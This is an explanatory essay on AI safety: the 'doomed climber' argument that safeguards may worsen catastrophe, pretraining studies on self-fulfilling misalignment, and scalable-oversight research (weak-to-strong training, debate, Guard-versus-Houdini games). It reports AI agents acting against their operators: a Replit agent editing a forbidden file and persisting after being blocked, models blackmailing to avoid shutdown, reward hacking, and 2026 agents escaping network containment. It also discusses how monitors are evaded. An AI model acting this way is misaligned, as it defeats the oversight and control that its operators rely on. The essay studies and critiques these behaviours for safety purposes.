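In *AI Safety* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne assume that AI threatens human existence and argue that safety measures may increase the threat. This goes further than the distraction argument, which treats work on controlling a superintelligence as at worst a poor use of time and money. They offer their argument partly as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but hardly anyone wants to accept the conclusion. Anyone who rejects it has to find the faulty premise.

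### The doomed climber

They imagine a climber who is four feet up a cliff and certain to fall from it sooner or later. She asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't get her to the top, but it will let her climb higher before she falls, so it would be irresponsible to give it to her. The same reasoning about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen at some point. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
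2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

Suppose AI's power rises by one level a year. A failure at level 1 kills 10,000 people, and each further level multiplies the deaths by ten. Without a safeguard, AI fails at level 2 and kills 100,000 people. A safeguard that delays the failure by two years, to level 4, raises the death toll by 9.9 million, to 10 million.

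Cappelen and colleagues' argument applies only to a technology that keeps growing more powerful and a safeguard that helps it do so. They do not object to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

### Dropping each premise

If a safeguard might prevent failure permanently, the first premise is false. In the example, the safeguard would then have to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time to be worth having, because a 1 per cent chance of 10 million deaths is as bad on average as 100,000 certain deaths. That threshold depends on how steeply the harm rises. If deaths only doubled with each level, the two failures would kill 20,000 and 80,000 people, and the threshold would fall to 75 per cent.

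Cappelen and colleagues argue that making disasters rarer does not help by itself, because a rarer disaster comes later, when AI is more powerful. The safety improvements that optimists expect would have to come faster than the danger grows. Suppose the chance of failure is 10 per cent at level 1 and the deaths again rise tenfold with each level. If the chance falls to a fifth of its previous value at each level, the expected deaths are 1,000 at level 1, 2,000 at level 2 and 4,000 at level 3, and they keep doubling. If it falls to a twentieth, AI will probably never fail, and the expected deaths are 1,000, 500 and 250, with a total that never exceeds 2,000 however powerful AI becomes.

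They doubt that safety can improve so quickly. Every safeguard relies on regulators, programmers and physical switches, which can only be made so reliable. They also argue that improvements get harder as safeguards approach perfection, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, whereas doing damage takes no precision. People might use AI itself to build better safeguards, but even if AI were as good at protecting as at harming on average, a single random shift towards harm could cause a disaster. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have since defended similar doubts against critics who think alignment can succeed, arguing among other things that AIs will form goals that conflict with human ones.

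These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually if AI's power rises without limit, but they don't make one certain. In answer to another objection, Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that nobody can be certain of a final catastrophe, because a superintelligence might ignore people the way people ignore ants. A superintelligence that ignored people might never kill 10,000 of them either.

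The second premise fails if people can limit the damage, as a net under the cliff would. In the example, emergency measures would have to prevent 99 per cent of the deaths at level 4 to bring them down to the 100,000 expected without the safeguard. Cappelen and colleagues call this reply mitigation. They don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing a drug against a virus that an AI has released, unless it encourages faster AI development. But they think it would do little against a final catastrophe, because it relies on the same fallible people and devices, and because damage is easier to cause than to undo. Cancelling the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond, for example, would take extraordinarily precise work.

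Mitigation might also change when failures happen, and a wider spread of dates increases the expected harm even if the average date stays the same. A failure that is certain to happen at level 3 kills a million people, while one that is equally likely to happen at level 2 or level 4 kills about five million on average.

They allow one exception. Handles fixed to the cliff could be a great idea even though the climber would go higher, because they would make a fall less likely and give her something to grab on the way down. The exception is broader than it might seem. On the city grid, spare generators and a crew that can balance supply by hand reduce the harm from a failure at any level, and they don't make the AI more powerful.

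Those whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists reply that the first failure is not all that counts. Some argue that the extra years of AI might bring benefits, although in the example these would have to save more than 9.9 million lives. Cappelen and colleagues consider relying on such benefits a gamble, since an AI able to cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. Other holists hope that people would learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb, and that people may be too slow to apply what they learn.

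A third kind of holist thinks the worst will happen whatever anyone does, so people may as well prevent smaller disasters on the way. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. They obviously should, even though this makes the first successful attack much bigger. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that the case of AI is less certain, and that apparent safety there could attract investment and bring the final disaster forward. They present holism as a challenge to the third premise, but the village example seems to count against the second, because saving the village makes the first disaster bigger but the overall result better.

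Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of safeguard. A safeguard makes an eventual failure more damaging only if developers respond by building more powerful systems, and a legal limit on power would make it less damaging. In an online discussion of *AI Safety*, one reader objected that the central measure people are calling for is to pause or halt development, and that the climber analogy fits Yudkowsky's proposals very poorly. The paper does mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of its argument, so the two sides may want much the same policy.

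The premise is most plausible for work that makes models do as they are told. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a critical file after being told not to, and kept trying after the company blocked its access. A method that prevented this would make agents both safer and easier to sell. Young, a researcher who studies how training shapes models' motives, summarises, without endorsing, the wider worry that models' bad behaviour is becoming a bottleneck for AI's capabilities, so improving their behaviour lets capabilities advance faster. *What just happened?*, a critique of the field, concludes that alignment research is no longer "robustly good for the world" under any widely used definition.

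Such a method prevents damage if the company would have released the agent anyway, but does harm if it leads the company to release an agent it would otherwise have held back.

Few people will want to reject the fourth premise. A company that had promised a regulator it would install a safeguard might feel obliged to do so even if it expected worse results, but Cappelen and colleagues call this reason for rejecting the premise "a bit desperate". Their argument is sound for a safeguard that only delays failure and encourages developers to go further in the meantime, but it doesn't show that most safeguards are like that.

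### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Talk about dangerous AI might do harm more directly, because developers train their models on it. In 2025, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, which is that models behave badly partly because their training text says AIs will.

Anthropic's *Persona selection model* helps explain how this could happen. In pretraining, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict how text continues. To do that well, it has to produce realistic conversations and stories with believable characters. When developers later turn the model into an assistant, it may draw on training text about how AI assistants behave.

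Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives a harmless example. Researchers trained a model on sentences stating that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

Turner told Transformer that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical", although he thought the mechanism was probably real. He said that much of the bad behaviour seen in models closely resembles what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may be finding only the behaviour they look for, or the predictions may have helped cause the behaviour. Researchers couldn't tell these explanations apart by observing finished models, so they needed to train otherwise similar models on different text.

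### A controlled study

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models that had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), far fewer than the largest commercial models have. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens, including higher-quality text, in a shorter stage called midtraining.

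The researchers varied only the material about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, which was about 9 per cent of the web text, and filled the gap with repeats of other documents. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, until these made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AIs in these documents behaved badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

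They then asked each model 4,174 questions that offered an AI a good and a bad course of action. The bad option, such as avoiding shutdown, would help an AI pursue many possible goals. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Training text about AI | Questions based on articles | Questions based on a textbook |
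|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| More bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| More good examples | 9% | 6% |

The textbook questions are the fairer test. For each article question, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations, so a model might score well partly because it had seen similar cases. They generated none for the textbook questions, and the good examples still reduced bad choices from 40 to 6 per cent.

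The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. The increase from 45 to 51 per cent did not appear on the textbook questions, and a model choosing at random would score 50 per cent on either set. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed neutral and favourable material as well as frightening material.

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The good examples still helped afterwards. On the article questions, with an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on unaltered text chose the bad option 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained with more good examples did so 9 per cent of the time.

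The harm from the bad examples did not last through post-training. Afterwards, the model that had seen more of them behaved better than the model trained on unaltered text, perhaps because a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But when the researchers added the bad examples only towards the end of the earlier training, some of the harm lasted.

Good examples also worked when models saw them only in the last 1 per cent of the training before post-training. After post-training, these models chose the bad option 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for models that saw the examples throughout. A company could therefore try the method without training a model from scratch. The method lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

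Choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world. The researchers also could not afford to repeat the training to measure how much results vary by chance, and they left out the reasoning training that leading companies now use.

### Larger models and harder tests

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* filled some of these gaps. It describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. One version was trained on 230,000 of the good documents from Tice and colleagues, one on 230,000 of the bad documents, and one on neither. OpenAI then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning but not in safety, so that safety training wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

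On the original questions, the three versions ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the version trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, for instance on coding tasks they could complete only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

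On one test of concern for human welfare, the version trained on bad documents did better than the one trained on good ones. The researchers suggest that both kinds of document may make misbehaviour more noticeable to a model, which then learns good behaviour more easily. If so, including writing about AI risk in training data might do some good.

Anthropic got more encouraging results from different documents. In earlier tests, its models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (the company's account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In further experiments, the improvement from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns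 from rewards.

Many of Anthropic's documents describe the principles and character Claude is meant to have, whereas the ones OpenAI used described fictional AIs making particular choices. Anthropic also used reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless, while OpenAI's later training left safety out. Either difference might explain why Anthropic's gains lasted when OpenAI's faded.

Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training was ordinary chat, so when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, probably including science fiction. As evidence, they found that a model behaved worse in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Anthropic made a stronger claim in public, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according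 to Euronews (2026).

The experiments support that explanation but don't prove it, because good stories could improve a model's behaviour even if bad stories had not caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour from 22 per cent to almost nothing by training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises people facing ethical dilemmas. A modest amount of well-chosen later training could therefore almost eliminate the behaviour in those tests, whatever its cause.

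Later training can also undo good examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used models of up to 110 billion parameters that assign crews to trading voyages. They trained one on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for sharing work fairly, and then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When fairness and cost conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they repeated the process with 2 per cent of the examples changed to favour the cheaper crew over the fairer one, the resulting model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

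But in conversation, the two models endorsed the charter about equally. A developer who relied on what they said would have thought both were safe. Cappelen and colleagues should worry most about this kind of safeguard, because it could persuade a company to build something more powerful without making it much safer. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar danger when they trained a model on scenarios very like their tests. Its test scores improved, but its behaviour on a broader set of checks did not, so the training had mainly made misbehaviour harder to detect.

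*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports another limit. It studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. Training on invented documents taught a model to believe that reward hacking was compatible with being well behaved, but that belief did not prevent the wider bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues also found that their good examples did not stop bad behaviour from spreading in this way.

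The researchers doing this work are cautious about whether their results will hold for larger models. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence of how their methods scale. Tice's group, Geodesic Research, told potential donors on the funding site Manifund that if its project failed, a likely reason would be that early results did not extend to larger models and more realistic tests. Baines and colleagues conclude that the public evidence is not enough to show that the method solves the central difficulties of aligning powerful AI. They ran most of their experiments only once, in an invented setting, and they expect leading companies to have better unpublished methods.

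### Publishing safeguards or keeping them secret

That last uncertainty is one of the drawbacks of secrecy. Tice and colleagues released their models, documents and test questions, and within about two months OpenAI's researchers used the documents to show that the effect faded in realistic settings. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's more hopeful result in the same way because, according to Geodesic Research, *Teaching Claude Why* doesn't give enough detail to repeat the work. Secrecy can also make a safeguard look better than it is. METR, which saw examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

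Publishing safeguards can also do harm, because a detailed account of what a monitoring system looks for can help criminals get past it as well as help engineers improve it. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use methods like theirs to give models bad values, though they think there are easier ways to do it.

The account may also end up in training data. Transformer reports that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's research, probably because it had trained on transcripts the company had published. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety and security, argues for keeping discussion of security measures out of training data. A misbehaving model would then have to work out for itself how to get round them, and would be more likely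 to make a mistake that people could catch.

The case for openness is strongest for results and weakest for operational details. Outsiders can learn a lot about a monitoring system from how often it misses bad behaviour and how the testers measured that. They rarely need to know what triggers it, and a company can show that to independent evaluators in confidence. Test questions and transcripts are a harder case, because other researchers need them to check a result, but this material loses much of its value once models have trained on it.

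Filtering can keep a published document out of a model's training while leaving it available to people. It doesn't protect against misuse by people, and an agent with internet access could still find the document later. Developers could also let a model learn sensitive material but control when it can use it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a way to isolate knowledge with both good and harmful uses in particular parts of a model, which developers can then switch on or off.

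### Silence, filtering or better examples

None of this gives people much reason to stop writing about dangerous AI. Tice and colleagues' filter removed about 46 billion tokens of web text, so a 10,000-token essay would have been roughly one part in 4.6 million of what it removed. AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about misaligned AI, made this argument before the controlled study appeared. It called anything it wrote a drop in the ocean and expected later training to matter much more than pretraining. It also compared worrying about such essays to locking oneself in a self-driving car whose destination depends on everything ever written, then begging people not to mention Death Valley, when the proper remedy is a car that goes where its passengers choose.

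The drop-in-the-ocean argument is weaker for writing about a particular model, because a later version may take that writing as a description of itself. The transcripts that affected Claude 4 were of this kind. Laboratories that publish such material have good reason to mark it clearly, so that developers can leave it out of training.

There is more evidence for filtering than for silence, but most of it comes from one study of small models, and removing nearly all discussion of AI did much less than adding good examples. A model that has never read about deception may also be less able to help people detect it. It seems better to filter only test materials and details of monitoring. Developers could also label accounts of AI behaving badly instead of deleting them. In an experiment on a 120-billion-parameter model, Young and colleagues largely confined bad behaviour to a special mode by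 using documents that said AIs can misbehave only in that mode.

Adding accounts of well-behaved AI has the best evidence of the three, and developers can do it without asking anyone to stop writing. It is cheap enough to be worth doing even if the benefit at larger scales turns out to be small. But developers will still need to test what a model does when behaving well means giving something up, because the model trained on the charter stopped behaving well in that situation.

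## What tests show about overseeing stronger systems (2022–2026)

The researchers who trained a model on an invented charter could tell when it broke the charter because they knew what a fair decision looked like. People overseeing a superintelligence would often lack that knowledge. Scalable oversight refers to methods that weaker judges use to supervise work they could not do themselves.

Researchers can study such methods before a superintelligence exists by recreating the problem on a smaller scale. A weak judge, such as a small AI model or a person without the relevant expertise, supervises a stronger model on questions whose answers the researchers know but the judge does not. On the city grid, for instance, a small model might approve or reject switching plans from a much more capable model, while experienced engineers keep a list of which plans are safe. The small model stands in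 for humanity and the more capable one for a superintelligence.

A method that fails on these questions will probably fail on harder ones too. Success is weaker evidence because someone already knows the answers, as with spot checks on an oracle.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied whether a strong model that learns from a weak one must sink to its level. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later paper that builds on their method, sets it out in three steps:

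1. Train a small model on correct answers. Its score is the weak performance.
2. Let the small model answer new questions, and train a large model on those answers, mistakes included. The large model's score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train the large model on correct answers instead. Its score is the strong ceiling, the best that anyone could expect from the second step.

Burns and colleagues then calculated the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

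PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

Suppose the small model scores 60 per cent, the large model scores 72 per cent after learning from it, and the ceiling is 80 per cent. The large model has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the small model's score and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 would mean that the large model did no better than the small one, and a PGR of 1 would mean that it reached the ceiling despite the small model's mistakes.

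A large model can do better than the small model whose answers it is trained on because it may already have the needed skill from earlier training, so the answers only have to show it which skill to use. If the small model misjudges one switching plan in ten at random, the large model may learn a simple rule about overloaded lines that fits nearly all the answers, and apply it even where the small model did not. But if the small model always misjudges plans made during storms, the large model may learn that pattern of mistakes too.

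Burns and colleagues studied this copying of mistakes. They also tried changing the training to strengthen the large model's confidence in its own predictions, which improved results on most of their datasets. The change helps when the large model is right and its teacher is wrong. It is less reassuring as a way to control a superintelligence, because a system whose judgement had gone wrong would also learn to trust itself over the people correcting it.

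*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes the method mathematically and finds that its main limits come from the weak model and the training objective. A strong model that fits the weak model's answers too closely learns their errors. For one type of problem, and under certain assumptions, the paper proves that the strong model outperforms the weak one by at least the amount they disagree, so a strong model that copies the weak one perfectly gains nothing.

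The method also works less well as the gap between teacher and student grows. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) used an image-recognition benchmark on which the student's ceiling was 74 per cent. It varied how long the weak teacher trained and found that the PGR was substantial when the teacher was nearly as good as that ceiling, but fell steadily as the teacher got worse. This is a bad sign for supervising a superintelligence, because the gap between it and its human supervisors would be very large.

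Even a high PGR is limited evidence of safety. It measures average accuracy, and in the example above the student still gets 28 per cent of its answers wrong. Nobody could calculate it for a superintelligence doing work beyond human ability, because the third step needs correct answers. The students in these experiments also had no apparent reason to mislead their teachers, whereas a superintelligence might have one.

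### Two models arguing before a judge

Debate is meant to help oversee a model that might mislead its judge. Irving proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two models defend opposite answers to a question and try to expose the flaws in each other's case, and a weaker judge decides which is right. The designers of oracles had suggested questioning several machines that could not communicate, whereas the models in a debate hear each other and compete.

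The hope is that a judge can recognize a lie more easily when a debater points it out. A judge who cannot work out whether a switching plan is safe may still be able to check a debater's claim that a particular power line would overload, because this requires understanding only the disputed point.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) cites 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, which found that a judge can become more accurate by interacting with a stronger model. Engels, Baek and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 paper, ran their own debates to find out how this result depends on each side's ability. Two models argued for three rounds, and a third read the transcript and chose a winner. For questions about an article, the judge could not read the article, which gave the debaters an advantage in knowledge like the one a superintelligence would have over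 people.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. Engels and colleagues expected the second result because the debaters work against each other, so improvements in both can cancel out. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions. On a fourth, greater ability made little difference for judges or debaters.

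These results suggest that improving the judge is worthwhile even when the debaters are very persuasive. But debate depends on the two models really opposing each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might collaborate to deceive the judge. This is especially worrying when the debaters are two copies of the same superintelligence. Engels and colleagues also warn that some positions may be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true.

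### How success falls as the gap widens

Engels and colleagues wanted to predict how often oversight would succeed for a given difference in ability. They modeled it as a contest between a Guard that oversees and a Houdini that tries to defeat the oversight. They had models play against each other in four such games, and used the results to give every model a Guard rating and a Houdini rating for each game.

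The ratings are Elo scores, which chess players use. If a Guard has rating *G* and a Houdini has rating *H*, the Guard's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50 per cent chance. A Guard 200 points behind has a 24 per cent chance, and one 400 points behind has 9 per cent.

The researchers measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and compared that score with the model's rating in each game. They expected ability to make no difference below some minimum, then to improve play steadily, and to stop mattering once a model played perfectly.

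They checked this with a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can bring the total to 21. By the same reasoning, a player who reaches 1, 6 or 11 can also force a win. Once a model has found this strategy, more intelligence doesn't help it play better, and the ratings did level off at that point. If people could turn oversight into a task like this, a superintelligence would have no advantage over a competent overseer.

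The four oversight games gave less clear-cut results. The estimates in the last column assume that the overseer's general score is 400 points lower than the overseen system's, and that people choose the most favourable number of oversight steps.

| Game | The overseer's task | What greater general ability does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a hidden killer among them | Helps both sides, the villagers more | 13.5% |
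| Debate | A judge must choose the correct side | Helps judges but not debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must notice a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Helps both sides, the model hiding the fault more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI escaping in a role-played story | Helps monitors but hardly helps the AI | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate, 51.7 per cent, is far higher than the others but less than two points better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, a player acting at random would almost never win, so the lower figures for those games may reflect more skill. As the gap widens beyond 400 points, the success rate generally falls, and in debate it approaches 50 per cent.

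For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite American safety standards that require a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. None of the four games comes close to that reliability. No one knows how many points would separate people from a superintelligence, because a ranking of chatbots measures neither.

### Climbing in smaller steps

People might do better by dividing a large gap in capability into several small ones. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Clymer and colleagues had proposed something similar for safety cases, and Engels and colleagues worked out when this approach helps.

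Each extra step makes the task easier but adds another chance to fail, since every step must succeed. Which effect is larger depends on whether the game favours overseers. Suppose the total gap is 800 points, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. The table compares a game that gives an overseer a 600-point advantage over an equally capable opponent with one that gives it no advantage.

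| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance that all succeed, with the advantage | Chance that all succeed, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 1% |
| 2 | 400 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 65% | 0.03% |

With the advantage, four steps nearly triple the chance of success, though eight do slightly worse than four. Without it, the overseer is more likely to lose than win at every step, so adding steps makes success less likely. Small steps can therefore extend a method of oversight to stronger systems only if it already works between equals. Engels and colleagues recommend designing tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the system it watches.

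The calculation assumes the steps are independent, but a fault that one overseer missed might also affect the next. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps. They also told the models to act deceptively, and a model with deceptive aims of its own might behave differently. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better mainly because their altered programs worked more often, not because the faults were harder to spot. In Wargames, another AI model decided whether an imaginary escape had succeeded.

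The players included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The best models of December 2026 far surpass them, which is a reason to distrust the exact percentages. The conclusion that the overseer needs an advantage is more durable because it follows from the mathematical model, regardless of which systems played.

### Oversight at AI companies in late 2026

AI companies already oversee systems that surpass most people at some kinds of work, though none is a superintelligence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models was low. The argument is a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would probably limit the damage from several other kinds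 of misalignment. The report claims only that the company was "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from severe misalignment it had missed.

The report's limitations section lists the main ways the chain could fail. The models might have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Some misalignment might appear only in particular circumstances and be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, so Anthropic is already using the kind of system it oversees to help check its oversight.

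In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

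Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access to company data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

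OpenAI had a more direct test on 20 September, when a research agent got around the network restrictions on its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. The company had strengthened its security after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades were insufficient. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its newest generation of models, as well as any internal use of those models with tools.

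北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and that human reviewers received it three minutes later and stepped in. The company decided not to restart the affected training run. The agent had escaped even though OpenAI's reward system already penalised escapes of this kind. Oversight worked in the sense that people found out quickly, but only after the agent had got through.

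Anthropic's monitoring was slower in another set of cases that 北京商报 describes. When the company went back over more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, it found three in which models had reached real systems outside the test because the isolation was misconfigured. Two affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had also failed in the September incident. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger containment for resuming training, including environments with no internet connection and tests in which its own best models searched for weaknesses. By November, OpenAI had a new halt system for research models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that the system can stop a model's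 output within 35 seconds of an order, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

A halt system can work even on a model that isn't corrigible, but the 35 seconds it takes begin only when somebody gives the order. In September up to 18 minutes passed before a person saw the alarm. With a wait that long, the halt would account for about 3 per cent of the total delay. Automatic stopping removes the wait for a person but still depends on detection. Wiener described this problem in 1960, when he wrote of an operator who can act but learns too late that he should.

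Detection may also be getting more difficult, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

### Why oversight has to keep working

A company that oversees one model successfully will soon have to oversee the next. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne explain why this matters by describing four ways humanity could survive advanced AI over the next few thousand years. (Cappelen and Hawthorne also helped write the argument about the doomed climber.)

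- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI does not destroy humanity, because its goals prevent it from doing so.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat these as four layers of protection and estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If every layer has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent. Oversight is the last layer, so it matters when the other three have failed and people face powerful systems whose goals are incompatible with human survival. If oversight's chance of working drops from 50 to 10 per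 cent while the other layers stay at 50, the risk rises from about 6 to 11 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues think oversight is unlikely to last for thousands of years, because no safeguard is perfect and small risks from many systems add up unless they are perfectly correlated. For example, if each of 70 successive systems carried an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 50 per cent (1 − 0.99⁷⁰).

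Engels and colleagues express the same idea as a half-life, the time after which there is an even chance that people have lost control. If each round of oversight fails with probability *p* and rounds come at intervals of τ, the half-life is τ × ln(½)/ln(1 − *p*). With a new system every six months, the half-life is a little over three years if the risk per round is 10 per cent, about 34 years if it is 1 per cent, and nearly 350 years if it is 0.1 per cent.

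One objection is that the risks are correlated and change from one system to the next. Successive systems often share designs, training methods and safeguards, so if the first ten turn out to be safe, people have some reason to think the eleventh will be too. They may also have learned how to make it safer. The total risk depends heavily on whether the risks are independent and constant.

| Risk from each of 70 systems | Total risk |
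|---|---|
| 1% each, independent | 50% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by a tenth of its value each time | 10% |
| Starts at 1% and rises by 3% of its value each time | 90% |
| An even chance that it is 2% for every system or zero for every system | 38% |
| 1% each, but either all the systems cause a catastrophe or none does | 1% |

If the risk falls by a tenth each time, the total stays at about 10 per cent however many systems follow. Correlation also reduces the total.

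Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards would stay ahead of new abilities for long. A new ability may appear before anyone has a safeguard for it, and enough of these gaps could add up to a disaster. The September escape fits this pattern on a small scale, since OpenAI's safeguards had fallen behind its agents. But people also noticed the failure and corrected it before the next round, which is what would make the risk fall.

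In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc, a researcher at Arb Research, disputes a different part of their case, arguing that they have not shown that powerful AI would want to destroy humanity. AI systems might serve some people at the expense of others, but countries do that too, and conflict between countries does not by itself imply human extinction. A system might also seek some power without seeking as much as possible, just as a father wants enough to look after his children without wanting to rule the world.

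If Svarc is right, the risks from separate systems still add up, but each could be much smaller. A system that people fail to oversee causes a catastrophe only if it also has dangerous aims or makes a terrible mistake. If 10 per cent of systems had dangerous aims and oversight failed for 10 per cent of those, each system would carry a 1 per cent risk from its aims. If only 1 per cent had dangerous aims, that risk would be 0.1 per cent, and the total risk across 70 independent systems would fall from about 50 per cent to about 7 per cent.

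People could also stop building more powerful systems before reaching the seventieth. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might persuade the world to agree to a ban, but only if AI clearly caused it and a small change could not easily have prevented it. The September escape did not meet the second condition. OpenAI blocked the route its agent had used, and work on more powerful models went on.

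## What it means for people to be in control (2022–2026)

Most writers would call the September escape at OpenAI a loss of control, because a machine did something its operators had tried to prevent. Chin and colleagues complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely define control, so readers cannot tell exactly what people would lose. One of their examples is *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell whose subtitle mentions "the problem of control".

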